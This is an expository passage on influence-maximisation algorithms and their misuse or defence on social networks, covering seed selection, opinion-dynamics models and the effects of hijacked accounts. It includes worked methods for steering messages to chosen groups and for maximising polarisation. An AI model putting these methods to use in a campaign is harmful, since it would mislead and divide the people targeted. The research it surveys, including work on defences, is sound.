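# Misuse of influence-maximisation algorithms for targeted persuasion and misinformation on social networks

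## How influence-maximisation algorithms choose whom to seed

Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a small group of people, called seeds, to receive a message first so that it spreads as far as possible through a social network. The seeds may pass the message to their contacts, who may pass it to theirs, in a chain called a cascade. The original motive was marketing, where a company with a limited stock of free samples wants to give them to customers whose friends will hear about the product. Public health was another motive, and *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (Zhang, 2026) cites peer-led health-information outreach as a typical use. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since 2001, and their algorithms now handle networks with more than a billion links.

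Influence-maximisation algorithms are dual-use because they can serve harmless and harmful campaigns without alteration. An algorithm of this kind takes a network, the probabilities that people will pass a message on, and a number of seeds, and returns a list of people. It doesn't use the message's content, so a vaccination reminder and a forged quotation yield the same list if people are equally likely to pass them on. Misinformation is false information, and disinformation is false information that somebody spreads with intent to deceive. Some writers, including Zaman and Chen (2025) in *Social Media Information Operations*, use "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people share in good faith. Their tutorial treats an information operation as an optimisation problem in which the operator decides who acts, how those accounts behave, what they post and how to distribute it. Seeding is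 one part of distribution, so a good choice of seeds is not enough for a working campaign.

### Reach, and what it leaves out

Influence-maximisation algorithms treat the network as a graph of n people and m directed links, each running from one person to another who might pick up a message from them. A person is active if they have taken up the message and may pass it on, and inactive otherwise. The reach of a set of seeds S, written σ(S), is the expected number of people, including the seeds, who are active once the message stops spreading. The task is to find the set of at most k people with the largest reach.

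Reach counts every active person equally. The outcome of a message is how much it changes people's knowledge, beliefs or behaviour, and the seeds with the largest reach may not produce the largest outcome. *Causal Influence Maximization with Steady-State Guarantees* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. One set of seeds activates three people who each gain 0.1 from the message, and another activates two who each gain 1. An algorithm that maximises reach chooses the first set, for a total gain of 0.3, although the second would give a total gain of 2. Reach and outcome can also differ when the aim is to mislead, because somebody who forwards a false claim as a joke adds one to its reach and perhaps nothing to the number of people who believe it.

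### From film ratings to graphs

The problem of choosing whom to seed dates from 2001, when Domingos and Richardson's *Mining the Network Value of Customers* criticised direct marketing for treating each customer as if she decided alone. The paper divides a customer's worth into her intrinsic value, which is the expected profit from selling to her, and her network value, which is the expected profit from the people she influences, the people they influence, and so on.

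Domingos and Richardson estimated network value using data from EachMovie, a film-recommendation site with 2.8 million ratings from 72,916 users. Such a site recommends films that similar users liked, so a recommendation formula gives a reasonable estimate of whose ratings influence whom. A few users had very high network value. In simulated campaigns, marketing to everybody lost money, while taking network value into account when choosing customers produced profits that ordinary direct marketing missed. These modelled profits depended on an assumption about how much an offer raises the chance that somebody sees a film, and the model's predictions correlated only 0.18 with users' later behaviour. Domingos and Richardson thought this was respectable for a model that took into account only each film's genre.

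In *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing* (2002), Richardson and Domingos applied the method to sites where customers review products and advise each other, and greatly reduced the computation required. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos dropped the profits and prices and posed the problem in the form given above, with only a graph, a budget of k seeds and expected reach. Most later algorithms start from this version.

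### Two models of how a message spreads

To compute σ(S) one needs a rule for how activation travels. Kempe and colleagues worked with two.

In the independent cascade model, a person who becomes active gets one chance to activate each inactive contact, and succeeds with a probability assigned to that link. The process runs in rounds and stops when a round activates nobody new. It resembles the spread of an infection, with the seeds as the first cases.

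In the linear threshold model, the influence of a person's contacts adds up. Each contact has a weight, and the weights for any one person total at most 1. Each person also has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and becomes active once the combined weight of their active contacts reaches it. The thresholds are random because the modeller does not know how easily each person is influenced, and so averages over the possibilities.

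In the independent cascade model, it makes no difference whether chance decides if a link transmits at the moment of transmission or before the campaign begins. This makes the model much easier to analyse, because one can flip a biased coin for every link in advance, keep the links that come up live, and delete the others. The people whom S activates are then exactly those reachable from S along live links. Kempe and colleagues proved that the linear threshold model has a similar description, in which each person keeps at most one incoming link, picked with probability equal to its weight. Under either model, σ(S) is the average number of people reachable from S over all the random choices of live links.

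### The greedy algorithm and its 63% guarantee

There are about 10^235 ways to choose 50 people out of a million, so trying every set is infeasible. Kempe and colleagues showed that finding the best set is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. Their proof for the independent cascade uses Set Cover, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection can together include every item. They represent each set and each item as a node, and add a link that always fires from each set to each of its items. Then k seeds can activate all the items if and only if k sets cover them. A fast exact method for choosing seeds would therefore give a fast way to solve Set Cover and every other problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

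What rescues the situation is a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. Take a set of seeds S and a larger set T that contains it. Reach is submodular if, for every further person v,

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

In words, a new seed adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger. In the live-link picture, once the coins have been flipped, v adds the people whom v can reach and the existing seeds cannot. Having more existing seeds can't increase the number of such people. The inequality therefore holds for every outcome of the coin flips, so it also holds on average.

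The greedy algorithm exploits this. It starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who raises σ the most given those already chosen, until the budget runs out. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for any submodular quantity that never falls as the set grows. If OPT is the best possible reach with k seeds, adding all k members of the best set would close whatever gap remains between the current reach and OPT. By diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does no worse. After k steps the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

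The expected spread, σ, can't be computed exactly on a large network, so Kempe and colleagues estimated it by simulating 10,000 cascades for each seed set. Because of the estimation error, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach only 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible σ, or slightly less than 63%, where ε is a small number the user chooses. The guarantee still holds if the user gives people different weights and maximises the total weight reached, which lets the algorithm favour a chosen audience over the general public. But if the model of spread or its probabilities are wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to how far a message actually spreads.

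The greedy algorithm usually does far better than its guaranteed minimum. Kempe and colleagues compared it with the obvious alternative of seeding the hubs, the people with the most connections, on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authorship. Under the linear threshold model, greedy reached about 18% more people than seeding the hubs, and over 40% more than seeding the people with the shortest average distance to everybody else. The hubs did worse because many of them are close together in the network, so their audiences overlap. In one setting, an independent cascade in which each link had a 10% chance of passing on influence, random seeds reached more people than the hubs once more than twelve seeds were used.

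### An example with eight people

In an example network of eight people, A to H, A and B each link to C, D and E, while F links to G and H. Each link passes a message on with probability 0.5, and the algorithm can choose two people as seeds.

A alone reaches 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 people on average. B also reaches 2.5, and F reaches 2. If A and B, the two largest hubs, are both seeds, then C, D and E each stay inactive only when their links to both seeds fail, which happens a quarter of the time. A and B together therefore reach 2 + 3 × 0.75 = 4.25 people on average. The greedy algorithm also starts with A (or B, since they tie), but then compares how many people each remaining person would add. B would add 1.75, because A already activates C, D and E half the time. F would add the full 2, so the algorithm picks F and reaches 4.5, the most that any pair can reach in this example.

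Two seeds drawn at random reach 2.83 on average, so choosing well matters a lot when the number of seeds is fixed. An alternative is to use more random seeds, which requires no knowledge of who links to whom. Three reach 4.00 on average, and four reach 5.04, which is more than the best pair reaches. The exact figures mean little because four seeds are half of this group of eight, but the trade-off is real. Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2020), in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks*, observe that mapping a whole network can cost so much that the money might be better spent on a few extra seeds.

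### Reverse-reachable sampling

For a decade, the greedy algorithm was too slow for the networks people would want to use it on. Each of its k steps estimates the reach of nearly every person in the network, and each estimate takes thousands of simulated cascades. Tang, Xiao and Shi (2014) note in *Influence Maximization* that it could run for days on a network of a few thousand people. On a network with 41.6 million people and 1.4 billion links, choosing 50 seeds would take about 10^22 elementary operations in the worst case. Faster rules of thumb existed, but they came with no guarantee.

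In *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012) sped up seed selection by working backwards. Their method starts from a random member of the audience and works out who would have activated them, whereas the greedy algorithm starts from a possible seed and works out whom that person would activate. They liken their approach to polling.

1. Pick a person t at random from the whole network.
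2. Look at the links that point to t and flip the coin for each. Wherever the link is live, add the person at its other end, and then treat the links that point to that person in the same way. Stop when no live links remain. The people collected, including t, form a reverse-reachable set: everybody who would have activated t in that one run of chance.
3. Repeat this until there is a large stock of such sets.
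4. Choose as the first seed the person who appears in the most sets. Set aside the sets that contain this person, choose whoever appears in the most of those left, and carry on up to k seeds.

The method works because the chance that a random reverse-reachable set contains at least one member of S is exactly σ(S)/n. The set contains a seed precisely when S would have activated t, and since t is picked at random from the network, the chance of that is the expected fraction of the network that S activates. In the eight-person example above, A is in the set whenever t is A, which has probability 1/8, and half the time when t is C, D or E, which adds 3/16. The total is 5/16, and eight times 5/16 is 2.5, the reach of A. The same samples can therefore be used to evaluate every possible seed set, whereas the greedy algorithm had to run new simulations for each candidate.

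The algorithm must still determine how many samples to draw. It needs fewer when OPT is large, because large cascades show up in fewer samples, but OPT is unknown at the start. TIM, an algorithm by Tang, Shi and Xiao, first computes a lower bound for OPT and derives the number of samples from it. With ε at 0.2, TIM chose 50 seeds on the network of 41.6 million people in under an hour on an ordinary machine. Their 2015 paper, *Influence Maximization in Near-Linear Time*, introduced a successor, IMM, which computes a tighter bound, reuses its early samples and runs up to a hundred times faster.

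The fastest runs do not guarantee 63% of the best possible reach. The IMM tests used a default setting of ε = 0.5, which lowers the guarantee by 50 percentage points, to 13%. The seeds IMM found still did about as well as those from an improved version of TIM, so the loose setting seems to have reduced reach very little in practice. The tests used real networks but set the link probabilities by convention instead of measuring influence. In the independent cascade tests, each link to a person with i incoming links had a probability of 1/i.

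Some of the original proofs needed correction. Tang and colleagues found a gap in the proof by Borgs and colleagues, and the corrected running time grows in proportion to the number of seeds. Chen (2018), in *An Issue in the Martingale Analysis of the Influence Maximization Algorithm IMM*, found an error in the proof for IMM and fixed it with minor changes that slow the algorithm slightly. In September 2026, Seddighin (2026), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time*, and Zhang, in a separate paper, independently removed the dependence on the number of seeds. Zhang developed the ideas and proofs with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra ultra. The running time now grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, however many seeds are chosen. This matters mainly to someone choosing many thousands of seeds, because the older bounds grow with each seed added. IMM was already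 fast enough for choosing 50. There is less room to improve the quality of the seeds. Seddighin notes that for directed networks in general, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the maximum possible influence unless P equals NP.

### Complex contagion

Everything so far assumes diminishing returns, which some behaviour may not show. In complex contagion, people adopt something, such as a risky or contested idea, only after several of their contacts have done so. Suppose that each of the eight people needs two active contacts. Seeding A or B alone then activates nobody else, but seeding both is certain to activate C, D and E. The second seed adds more than the first, which is the reverse of submodularity. The greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing its first seed, because no single seed activates anyone else. Kempe and colleagues showed that, in models that give everybody a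 fixed threshold, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a modest fraction of the best reach, assuming that P and NP differ.

The best seeds also change. The linear threshold model is somewhere between the two kinds of spread, because contacts reinforce each other but random thresholds keep returns from increasing on average. If each link in the example has a weight of 0.5, the average reach is as follows.

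| Seeds | Independent cascade | Linear threshold | Two active contacts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.25 | 5 | 5 |
| A and F | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |

The pair that performs best under the independent cascade is beaten under both other models, by a wide margin in the last column. When people need reinforcement, seeds should be near each other, and the overlap that the greedy algorithm avoids becomes an advantage. Chin and colleagues make the related suggestion of seeding random people together with one friend of each in such cases. A campaigner who misjudges how a message spreads can therefore use a sophisticated algorithm and still get worse seeds than the two largest hubs.

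### What the user of the algorithm must have

Influence-maximisation algorithms first require a map of the network. Domingos and Richardson wrote in 2001 that people who influence each other online leave a record of it, and that many of the sources are public. A platform has the record of its own users, while an outsider has only what the platform exposes. In a village or a school, somebody has to ask people about their connections. One substitute for a map is to seed a random friend of a random person, which tends to find better-connected people. Researchers have tried this in the field.

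Link probabilities are harder to obtain than links. Knowing that one person follows another does not reveal how often the first will repeat what the second posts. Kempe and colleagues did not try to estimate influence and used simple uniform values. More than twenty years later, Cao and colleagues still assume that the algorithm's user has a correct model of the spread. Their method also needs logged data, and their experiments learn from 200 simulated past cascades on the same network. Borgs and colleagues point out that networks and influence both shift over time, so the user has to keep redoing the calculation. A company that runs thousands of promotions a year could collect such cascade data, but it is less clear that a covert campaign pushing one rumour before one election could.

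People chosen as seeds can refuse, although the standard problem assumes that every seed costs the same and is certain to become active. Chin and colleagues warn that the most influential people may be the hardest to win over. An operator can avoid refusals by running inauthentic accounts, which hide who is behind them, but a new account starts without the connections that make a hub worth choosing.

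Finally, the message has to be one that people pass on. The algorithm cannot change how likely they are to do so, because it takes the link probabilities as an input. In the physicists' network, when every link had a 1% chance of passing the message on, each seed brought in about three further people. At 10%, a single well-chosen seed activated nearly a quarter of the network, some 2,400 people. That increase is much larger than the 18% that the greedy algorithm gained over seeding the hubs.

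## Mathematical results on turning the algorithms to harm or defence

Misusing influence maximisation usually requires changing only the algorithm's objective. The greedy algorithm normally maximises reach, but it can run on any score that a computer can estimate for a given set of seeds. A campaigner can replace reach with the number of people reached in one ethnic group, the average opinion of voters or the amount of disagreement between friends. A defender can replace reach with the number of people a rumour fails to reach.

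The 63% guarantee also holds for a new score if adding a seed never lowers the score and the score has diminishing returns. Reach within a chosen group meets both conditions, and so do some ways of scoring a campaign that counters a rumour with the truth. Disagreement can have increasing returns, and so can the benefit of removing accounts to stop a rumour. The greedy algorithm still gives an answer in those two cases, but there is no general assurance that the answer is good.

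### Reach within a chosen group

The smallest change is to count only some of the people. Suppose a campaigner in the eight-person network cares only about C, D and E, and cannot seed them directly. A and F, the best pair when everybody counted, now score 1.5, because A activates each of the three half the time and F has no link to any of them. A and B score 2.25, because each of the three stays inactive only if the links from both seeds fail.

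The greedy algorithm finds this new answer without modification. It first picks A, which scores 1.5. Adding B would then raise the score by 0.75, while adding F would not change it. The only change needed for reverse-reachable sampling is to draw the random person t from C, D and E instead of the whole network. A then appears in half of the samples, so its score is half of three, or 1.5.

The new seeds also keep the message away from outsiders. G and H, who might have contradicted it, never see it.

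### Outcomes instead of reach

Counting only a chosen group still treats everybody in it as equally worth activating. Cao and colleagues instead estimate what a cascade does to each person. Their method, causal influence maximisation, looks for the seeds that produce the largest total gain, which need not be the seeds with the largest reach. It assumes that the outcome for person i is

Y_i = α_i z_i + f_i⁺(K_i⁺) − f_i⁻(K_i⁻).

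Here z_i is 1 if the person ends up active and 0 otherwise, and α_i is the effect of being active. K_i⁺ is the number of active contacts whose influence raises the outcome, and K_i⁻ is the number whose influence lowers it. The functions f_i⁺ and f_i⁻ never fall as these numbers grow, and each further contact adds no more than the one before. Cao and colleagues illustrate the formula with a platform that gives a few users a "trusted source" badge. A user may gain from adopting the badge and from reading useful corrections by contacts who have it, but may lose from those contacts' repetitive notifications. Someone who never adopts the badge can still gain or lose, but reach does not count that person.

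Cao and colleagues call the total of these outcomes welfare, but the formula doesn't require Y_i to be good for anybody. If Y_i measured how firmly a person came to believe a false claim, the same calculation would be a search for the seeds that mislead people most. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend safeguards.

The method first fits α_i and the two functions to records of past cascades, which show who became active, how many active contacts each person had and what the outcome was. It then simulates new cascades from candidate seeds to estimate each person's chance of becoming active and expected number of active contacts. It puts these averages into the fitted formula to choose seeds greedily.

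Using averages is an approximation, because the outcome at the average number of contacts is not the average outcome. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a given network and number of seeds, the error shrinks with the square of the largest link probability. When links rarely transmit, two of a person's non-seed contacts very rarely both become active. The bound is therefore weakest for messages that spread easily. Some contacts can lower the outcome, so adding a seed can reduce the total, and the greedy guarantee then no longer applies.

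The experiments compared the total outcome from 15 seeds on five networks.

| Network | Causal method | Most connections | Largest reach | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodReads (book site) | 2774.02 | 2725.64 | 2735.66 | 2706.25 |
| BlogCatalog (blogs) | 2878.89 | 2412.85 | 2128.08 | 1090.12 |
| Contact-Pri (school contacts) | 164.00 | 149.00 | 156.00 | 94.80 |
| Pokec (social network) | 68.51 | 30.33 | 29.88 | 4.47 |
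| SD-100 (artificial) | 90.67 | 89.12 | 89.01 | 80.12 |

The causal method scored highest on every dataset, but its lead varied widely. On Pokec it scored more than twice as high as choosing the people with the most connections. The next-best method there, an older one that weights people by their individual response, scored 48.69. On GoodReads, even randomly chosen seeds came within 2.5% of the causal method's score.

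All of these outcomes are simulated. Four of the networks are real, but Cao and colleagues generated both the cascades on them and the outcomes, using a formula of the kind their method assumes for the outcomes. The results show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but they are not evidence that real people's beliefs follow the formula.

The training data would also be hard to get. On each of the four real networks, the method learned from 200 logged cascades, each started from 15 randomly chosen seeds, with an outcome recorded for every person. Random seeds matter because a campaigner who had always seeded popular people could not separate the effect of the message from other ways in which popular people's friends differ. An outsider would need to launch 200 such trial campaigns and measure people's beliefs after each. Computing power is a much smaller obstacle, since choosing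 the seeds on Pokec took 78 seconds on a single processor thread.

### Shifts in opinion

Reach treats people as either active or inactive, but an opinion can move by degrees. Zaman and Chen write the problem of an information operation in a form general enough to cover both:

maximise e(Θ) by choosing a, b, c and d,

subject to Θ(t+1) = f(Θ(t), a, b, c, d) and m(a, b, c, d) ≤ M.

Θ(t) lists every user's opinion at time t. The operator controls four things:

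- a, the actor, which may be an outsider running automated accounts or the platform itself
- b, behaviour, such as how often and when the accounts post or reply
- c, content, including its topic, sentiment and medium
- d, distribution, meaning which users to engage, where to place the message and on which sites.

The function f is the assumed rule by which opinions change, m is the cost and M is the budget. Only e represents the operator's aim. Influence maximisation is the special case in which opinions are 0 or 1, e is their sum, and the only choice left is whom to seed. Zaman and Chen wrote their tutorial partly for defence analysts, and their examples of e include raising average sentiment, building consensus and weakening an adversary's reach. Consensus means a low variance of opinion, so reversing the sign of that objective would make the operator seek to divide opinion instead.

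The best plan depends heavily on f. In the simplest rule, a person moves towards each opinion she sees by an amount proportional to its distance from her own, so the most extreme posts shift her opinion most. The operator should then have the accounts post the most extreme opinion available throughout, and only has to choose their targets. Under a bounded-confidence rule, people ignore any opinion too far from their own, so the same extreme accounts may influence nobody. Zaman and Chen consider bounded confidence more realistic, citing field experiments in which people rarely moved towards very distant views.

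Most of the mathematical work on manipulating opinion nevertheless uses a linear rule, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each person i has an innate opinion s_i, which never changes, and an expressed opinion z_i, which does. In every round she replaces her expressed opinion with a weighted average of her innate opinion and her contacts' expressed opinions:

z_i ← (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ_j w_ij),

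where w_ij is the strength of the link between i and j. The expressed opinions settle down, but people usually go on disagreeing because their innate opinions keep pulling them back. Take two friends joined by a link of strength 1, both with opinion 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an adversary changes the innate opinion of one friend to 0, she settles at 1/6 and the other at 1/3.

The average of these expressed opinions is 1/4, which is also the average of the innate opinions, 0 and 1/2. Chen and Rácz, in *Network disruption* (2020), prove that the two averages are always equal in this version of the model. Each link pulls the people at its two ends by equal and opposite amounts, so the pulls cancel. Moving anyone's innate opinion by a given amount therefore has the same effect on the average, however many links that person has, so a campaigner who wants to move the average gains nothing by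 choosing well-connected people.

Position matters again when influence runs one way, as when an account has a million followers and follows nobody, or when the campaigner can fix what somebody expresses. If the first friend always expresses 0, whatever she hears, the second settles at 1/4 instead of 1/3. An inauthentic account behaves like this because its operator decides what it posts. In 2013, Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas studied how to choose whose expressed opinions to fix. They proved that the problem is NP-hard but its objective has diminishing returns, as Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos recount in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (2020). The ordinary greedy algorithm therefore keeps its 63% guarantee.

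Raising the average opinion doesn't ensure the majority needed to win a vote, so Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, try to move the median opinion past a threshold. They add links between people, as a platform does when it recommends accounts to follow, without changing anyone's innate opinion. Finding the best links is NP-hard, so they use approximate methods that connect people near the threshold, or on the wrong side of it, to people who already favour the desired result. On real networks, these methods reversed the majority by increasing the number of links by at most 27%. An increase of about 11% was enough on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, where none of the tested methods that act on individuals reached the target.

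An increase of 27% is large, since users who follow 100 accounts on average would each follow about 27 more. Biondi and colleagues also assume that users accept every link the method selects, which real users would not. Only a platform could attempt a change this large, so the result is more relevant to the power of platforms than to covert campaigns by outsiders.

### Division

Some campaigns aim to make people disagree rather than to promote a particular opinion. Gaitonde and colleagues, and independently Chen and Rácz, studied such campaigns in 2020 using the Friedkin–Johnsen model. They measure disagreement as the sum of the squared differences in expressed opinion across each link, weighted by the link's strength. Polarisation is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion, regardless of who is linked to whom.

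Changing a second person's opinion can add more disagreement than changing the first. When an adversary changes one of the two friends' opinions from 0.5 to 0, the disagreement between them rises from zero to 1/36. Changing the other friend's opinion to 1 raises it to 1/9, so the second change adds three times as much as the first. Chen and Rácz use this example to show that the standard guarantee for greedy algorithms doesn't apply.

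Gaitonde and colleagues start from a population in complete agreement and give the adversary a budget R. The squares of all the changes to innate opinions may add up to at most R². They prove that disagreement can never exceed R²/4, however large the network is. The reasoning breaks any set of planted opinions into basic patterns, which are the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the network. Each pattern has a number λ, which is high if linked people have very different opinions in that pattern and low if they have similar ones. A pattern that uses the whole budget produces disagreement of

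R² × λ / (1 + λ)².

The numerator contains λ because disagreement requires linked people to differ. The denominator reflects friends averaging their opinions, which shrinks the pattern by a factor of 1 + λ. If an adversary sets friends sharply against each other, this averaging removes most of the effect. Setting two distant communities against each other preserves more of it, but few links join the communities, so little of it counts as disagreement. The adversary creates the most disagreement at λ = 1, where the formula gives R²/4. For the two friends pushed to 0 and 1, R² is 1/2 and λ is 2, so the formula gives 1/9, as before.

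If the adversary wants to increase polarisation and disagreement together, the most vulnerable networks are those that split into two groups with few links between them. The best strategy is then roughly to push the two groups apart. For a given total strength of links, the most resistant network links everybody equally to everybody else. Gaitonde and colleagues also consider people who form opinions online but argue with neighbours and co-workers offline. The adversary usually gains power when these two networks differ, because the online contacts who draw people's opinions together are no longer the people they argue with offline.

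Chen and Rácz study an adversary who takes over k accounts and can set their innate opinions to any value. They prove that the adversary's best choice for each account is always 0 or 1, and that polarisation can rise by at most 3k and disagreement by at most 8k times the largest total link strength of any one person. In this model, the damage is therefore at most proportional to the number of accounts taken over.

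Chen and Rácz tested how much damage is possible in practice on a network of 548 Twitter accounts that had discussed the 2013 Delhi election. Taking control of 20 accounts (3.6%) chosen by a greedy algorithm raised disagreement from 0.48 to 2.12. On a Reddit network of 556 people, taking control of 20 accounts raised it from 0.09 to 1.14.

These multiples are large partly because the starting values are so small. On the Twitter network, an adversary aiming to increase polarisation raised it from 0.29 to 2.34 by hijacking 20 accounts. Averaged over 548 people, the increase corresponds to a rise in the standard deviation of opinion from about 0.02 to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polarisation total also includes the hijacked accounts, whose own opinions the adversary had moved to an extreme.

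A simple method often worked nearly as well as the greedy algorithm. The adversary took over the accounts closest to the average opinion and pushed each to whichever extreme did more damage. On a simulated network in which every pair of people was equally likely to be linked, choosing the accounts with the most connections was only slightly better than choosing at random. On a simulated network with pronounced hubs, choosing the most connected accounts did worse than random choice at first but overtook it as the adversary took over more accounts. The adversary still needed some information. Pushing centrists to extremes chosen by coin toss had little effect on the Twitter network, and pushing random accounts to random extremes reduced disagreement in a simulated network of two opposed communities.

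These results rely on the linear rule, in which an extreme account shifts other users' opinions more than a moderate one does. The average innate opinion in the Twitter network was about 0.6. If people ignored any view more than 0.3 away from their own, a hijacked account at 0 or 1 would have no direct influence on the typical user. Chen and Rácz leave open how far their findings apply to other rules of opinion change.

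*Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (Tu, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) drops another strong assumption, that the adversary knows everybody's opinion. Its adversary sees only who is connected to whom, and moves k people to the extreme opinion 1. In tests on real networks, this adversary raised disagreement about as much as one who knew all the opinions. Tu and colleagues also proved that choosing the best k people is NP-hard, which Chen and Rácz had only conjectured for their own version of the problem.

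Because returns do not diminish, Tu and colleagues had to design a different algorithm to get any guarantee. Their guarantee applies when opinions start close together and k is a fixed share of the population. On a platform with a hundred million users, even 1% would be a million people. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem of what a small campaign could do within the model.

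A defender can use the same mathematics. Gaitonde and colleagues model a defender who decides, before the adversary moves, how much to protect each person, for instance by teaching them to recognise false news. For many of the adversary's possible aims, the defender can compute the best allocation of protection efficiently. The defender must still know the network and correctly guess the adversary's aim.

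### Blocking a rival message

In *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (2011), Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi studied how a defender can choose whom to convince of a true message so that as few people as possible adopt a false one. They proved that this problem is NP-hard. In several versions, convincing more people at the start brings diminishing returns in the number saved from the false message, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee applies. In most of their experiments, choosing well-connected people did about as well as the greedy algorithm. Zaman and Chen recommend the greedy algorithm for counter-messaging.

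A platform can also stop a message by blocking accounts along its path. In *Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling*, Chen and Wang (2026) study how to choose k accounts to block when the sources of a message are known. They score each choice by how much it reduces the message's expected reach. Like disagreement, this score can have increasing returns, because a message may have two routes to the same person. In one of their examples, a source has a 50% chance of activating each of two people. Either of them is certain to activate a third person, who is certain to activate a fourth. Blocking one of the first two people reduces expected reach by one person. Blocking the other as well reduces it by a further 1.5, because the message then has no route left.

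Chen and Wang avoid this problem by counting only the people whom blocking a single account would protect. This count never overstates the true benefit, and it does have diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm works well on it. They then use fresh simulations to check how close the result comes to the best possible. On a network of 1.13 million YouTube users, blocking 100 accounts reduced the estimated number of people reached, excluding the sources, by 44%, from about 80,900 to 45,100.

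This result depends on knowing the sources and acting before the message has started to spread. A platform in that position could often stop the message completely by removing the sources. Chen and Wang's method instead blocks only people who would have passed the message on but have done nothing yet. It also doesn't use any information about whether the message is false, so a government could use it to contain an accurate report of a massacre as easily as a rumour.

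Late detection weakens both approaches. Suppose A in the eight-person network starts a rumour that reaches, on average, 1.5 of C, D and E. A defender who convinces C and D of the truth beforehand cuts this average to 0.5. One round later, A has used its single chance on each link, and the defender can no longer change the number of people who adopted the rumour.

Delay also makes a fixed budget less effective in a longer cascade. If each person passes a rumour to two people who have not heard it, a defender who acts before it starts can stop it entirely by blocking the source's two contacts. After five rounds, 63 people have heard it, and the 32 newest are about to tell 64 more. Blocking two of those 64 prevents only 1/32 of the remaining spread.

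A defender may not be able to act sooner. Zaman and Chen note that unusually fast spread could help identify misinformation, but it often becomes visible only after the message has travelled widely, so they see more promise in judging the content itself. A covert campaigner has an advantage because he knows the sources and the starting time before anyone else does.

The standard models may exaggerate the harm caused by delay, because they assume that a person who has adopted a message never changes her mind. In *From Propagation to Protection*, Zahoor, Bashir and Gillani (2026) propose a model in which supportive and hostile contacts can raise, lower or reverse a person's awareness of, say, a safety warning. Under this model, a correction could still help someone whom a false message had already reached.

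Zahoor and colleagues also replace the objective. They give each person a minimum safe level of awareness and a weight for how badly that person would suffer below it, then choose seeds to minimise the total weighted shortfall. The greedy algorithm still has a guarantee, though a weaker one than 63%. On six networks, this approach reduced harm more than maximising or minimising spread did, as expected of a method designed to reduce harm. It requires a list of the most vulnerable people, which an attacker could use to set the weights for a campaign against them.

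### Wrong link probabilities

All of these guarantees assume that the model's link probabilities are right. The eight-person network shows how much an error in them might matter. A campaigner who believes that every link transmits half the time will seed A and F. The table gives the average reach of that pair, and of A and B, under three possible sets of true probabilities.

| True link probabilities | A and B | A and F |
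|---|---|---|
| All 0.5, as the campaigner believes | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| All 0.1 | 2.57 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 for F's links, 0.5 for the rest | 4.25 | 3.7 |

If every link is much weaker than the campaigner believes, A and F are no longer the best pair, but their reach is less than 3% below that of A and B. The forecast is much less accurate, since the campaigner expected to reach 4.5 people and reaches 2.5. Overestimating only F's links reduces reach more, because it makes F look better than B when F is worse. The reach of A and F is then 13% below that of A and B. This second kind of error is plausible on real platforms, where some hubs have many followers who rarely share their posts.

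A cautious campaigner could seed A and B, which come within 6% of the better pair in all three cases. Chen and Wang cite several robust versions of influence maximisation that allow for an uncertain model in this way. However, allowing for uncertain probabilities does not protect a campaigner who assumes the wrong kind of spread, such as by treating a complex contagion as an independent cascade.

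Cao and colleagues tested their method under stronger spread by raising all the link probabilities by up to 20%. The chosen seeds stayed within 0.7% of those that the greedy algorithm would pick if it knew the true outcome functions. The test was mild because they ran it on GoodReads, where random seeds already do nearly as well as the best ones, and because it challenged the method's averaging shortcut but didn't give the method wrong information about which links are strong. They leave uncertain models of spread to future work.

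Another remedy is to learn the probabilities while running campaigns. Zaman and Chen describe methods that start with a guess about each link and revise it as real attempts to activate people succeed or fail. The initial guess then matters less, but the user has to run campaigns to learn. This favours a platform or a large advertiser over somebody with one rumour to spread, and a defender can learn little from a cascade that is nearly over.

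## Simulations of manipulated social networks

The theorems above mostly describe how one message or opinion spreads through a network in which nothing else is happening. On a real platform, a false post competes with thousands of others for space in people's feeds, and readers may come to distrust the account behind it. Researchers study these complications with agent-based models, computer simulations in which each user, or agent, follows a few rules and the overall result emerges from their interactions.

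Simulations let researchers study how much harm falsehoods do without spreading them to real users, which would be unethical. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, add that experiments on live platforms are costly and that researchers can get little data from the companies. Researchers can also simulate the same network with and without a campaign, and count the people who saw a post but didn't share it.

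### The Indiana University model

The model that Truong and colleagues use comes from Indiana University, and an earlier version appears in Lou, Flammini and Menczer's *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019).

1. Ordinary people and inauthentic accounts form a network in which accounts follow each other.
2. At each step, an account either posts a new message or reshares one from its feed.
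3. The message enters the feeds of that account's followers. A feed holds only the 15 most recent messages, so each arrival pushes out an older one.
4. The simulation continues until the average quality of the messages in people's feeds settles down.

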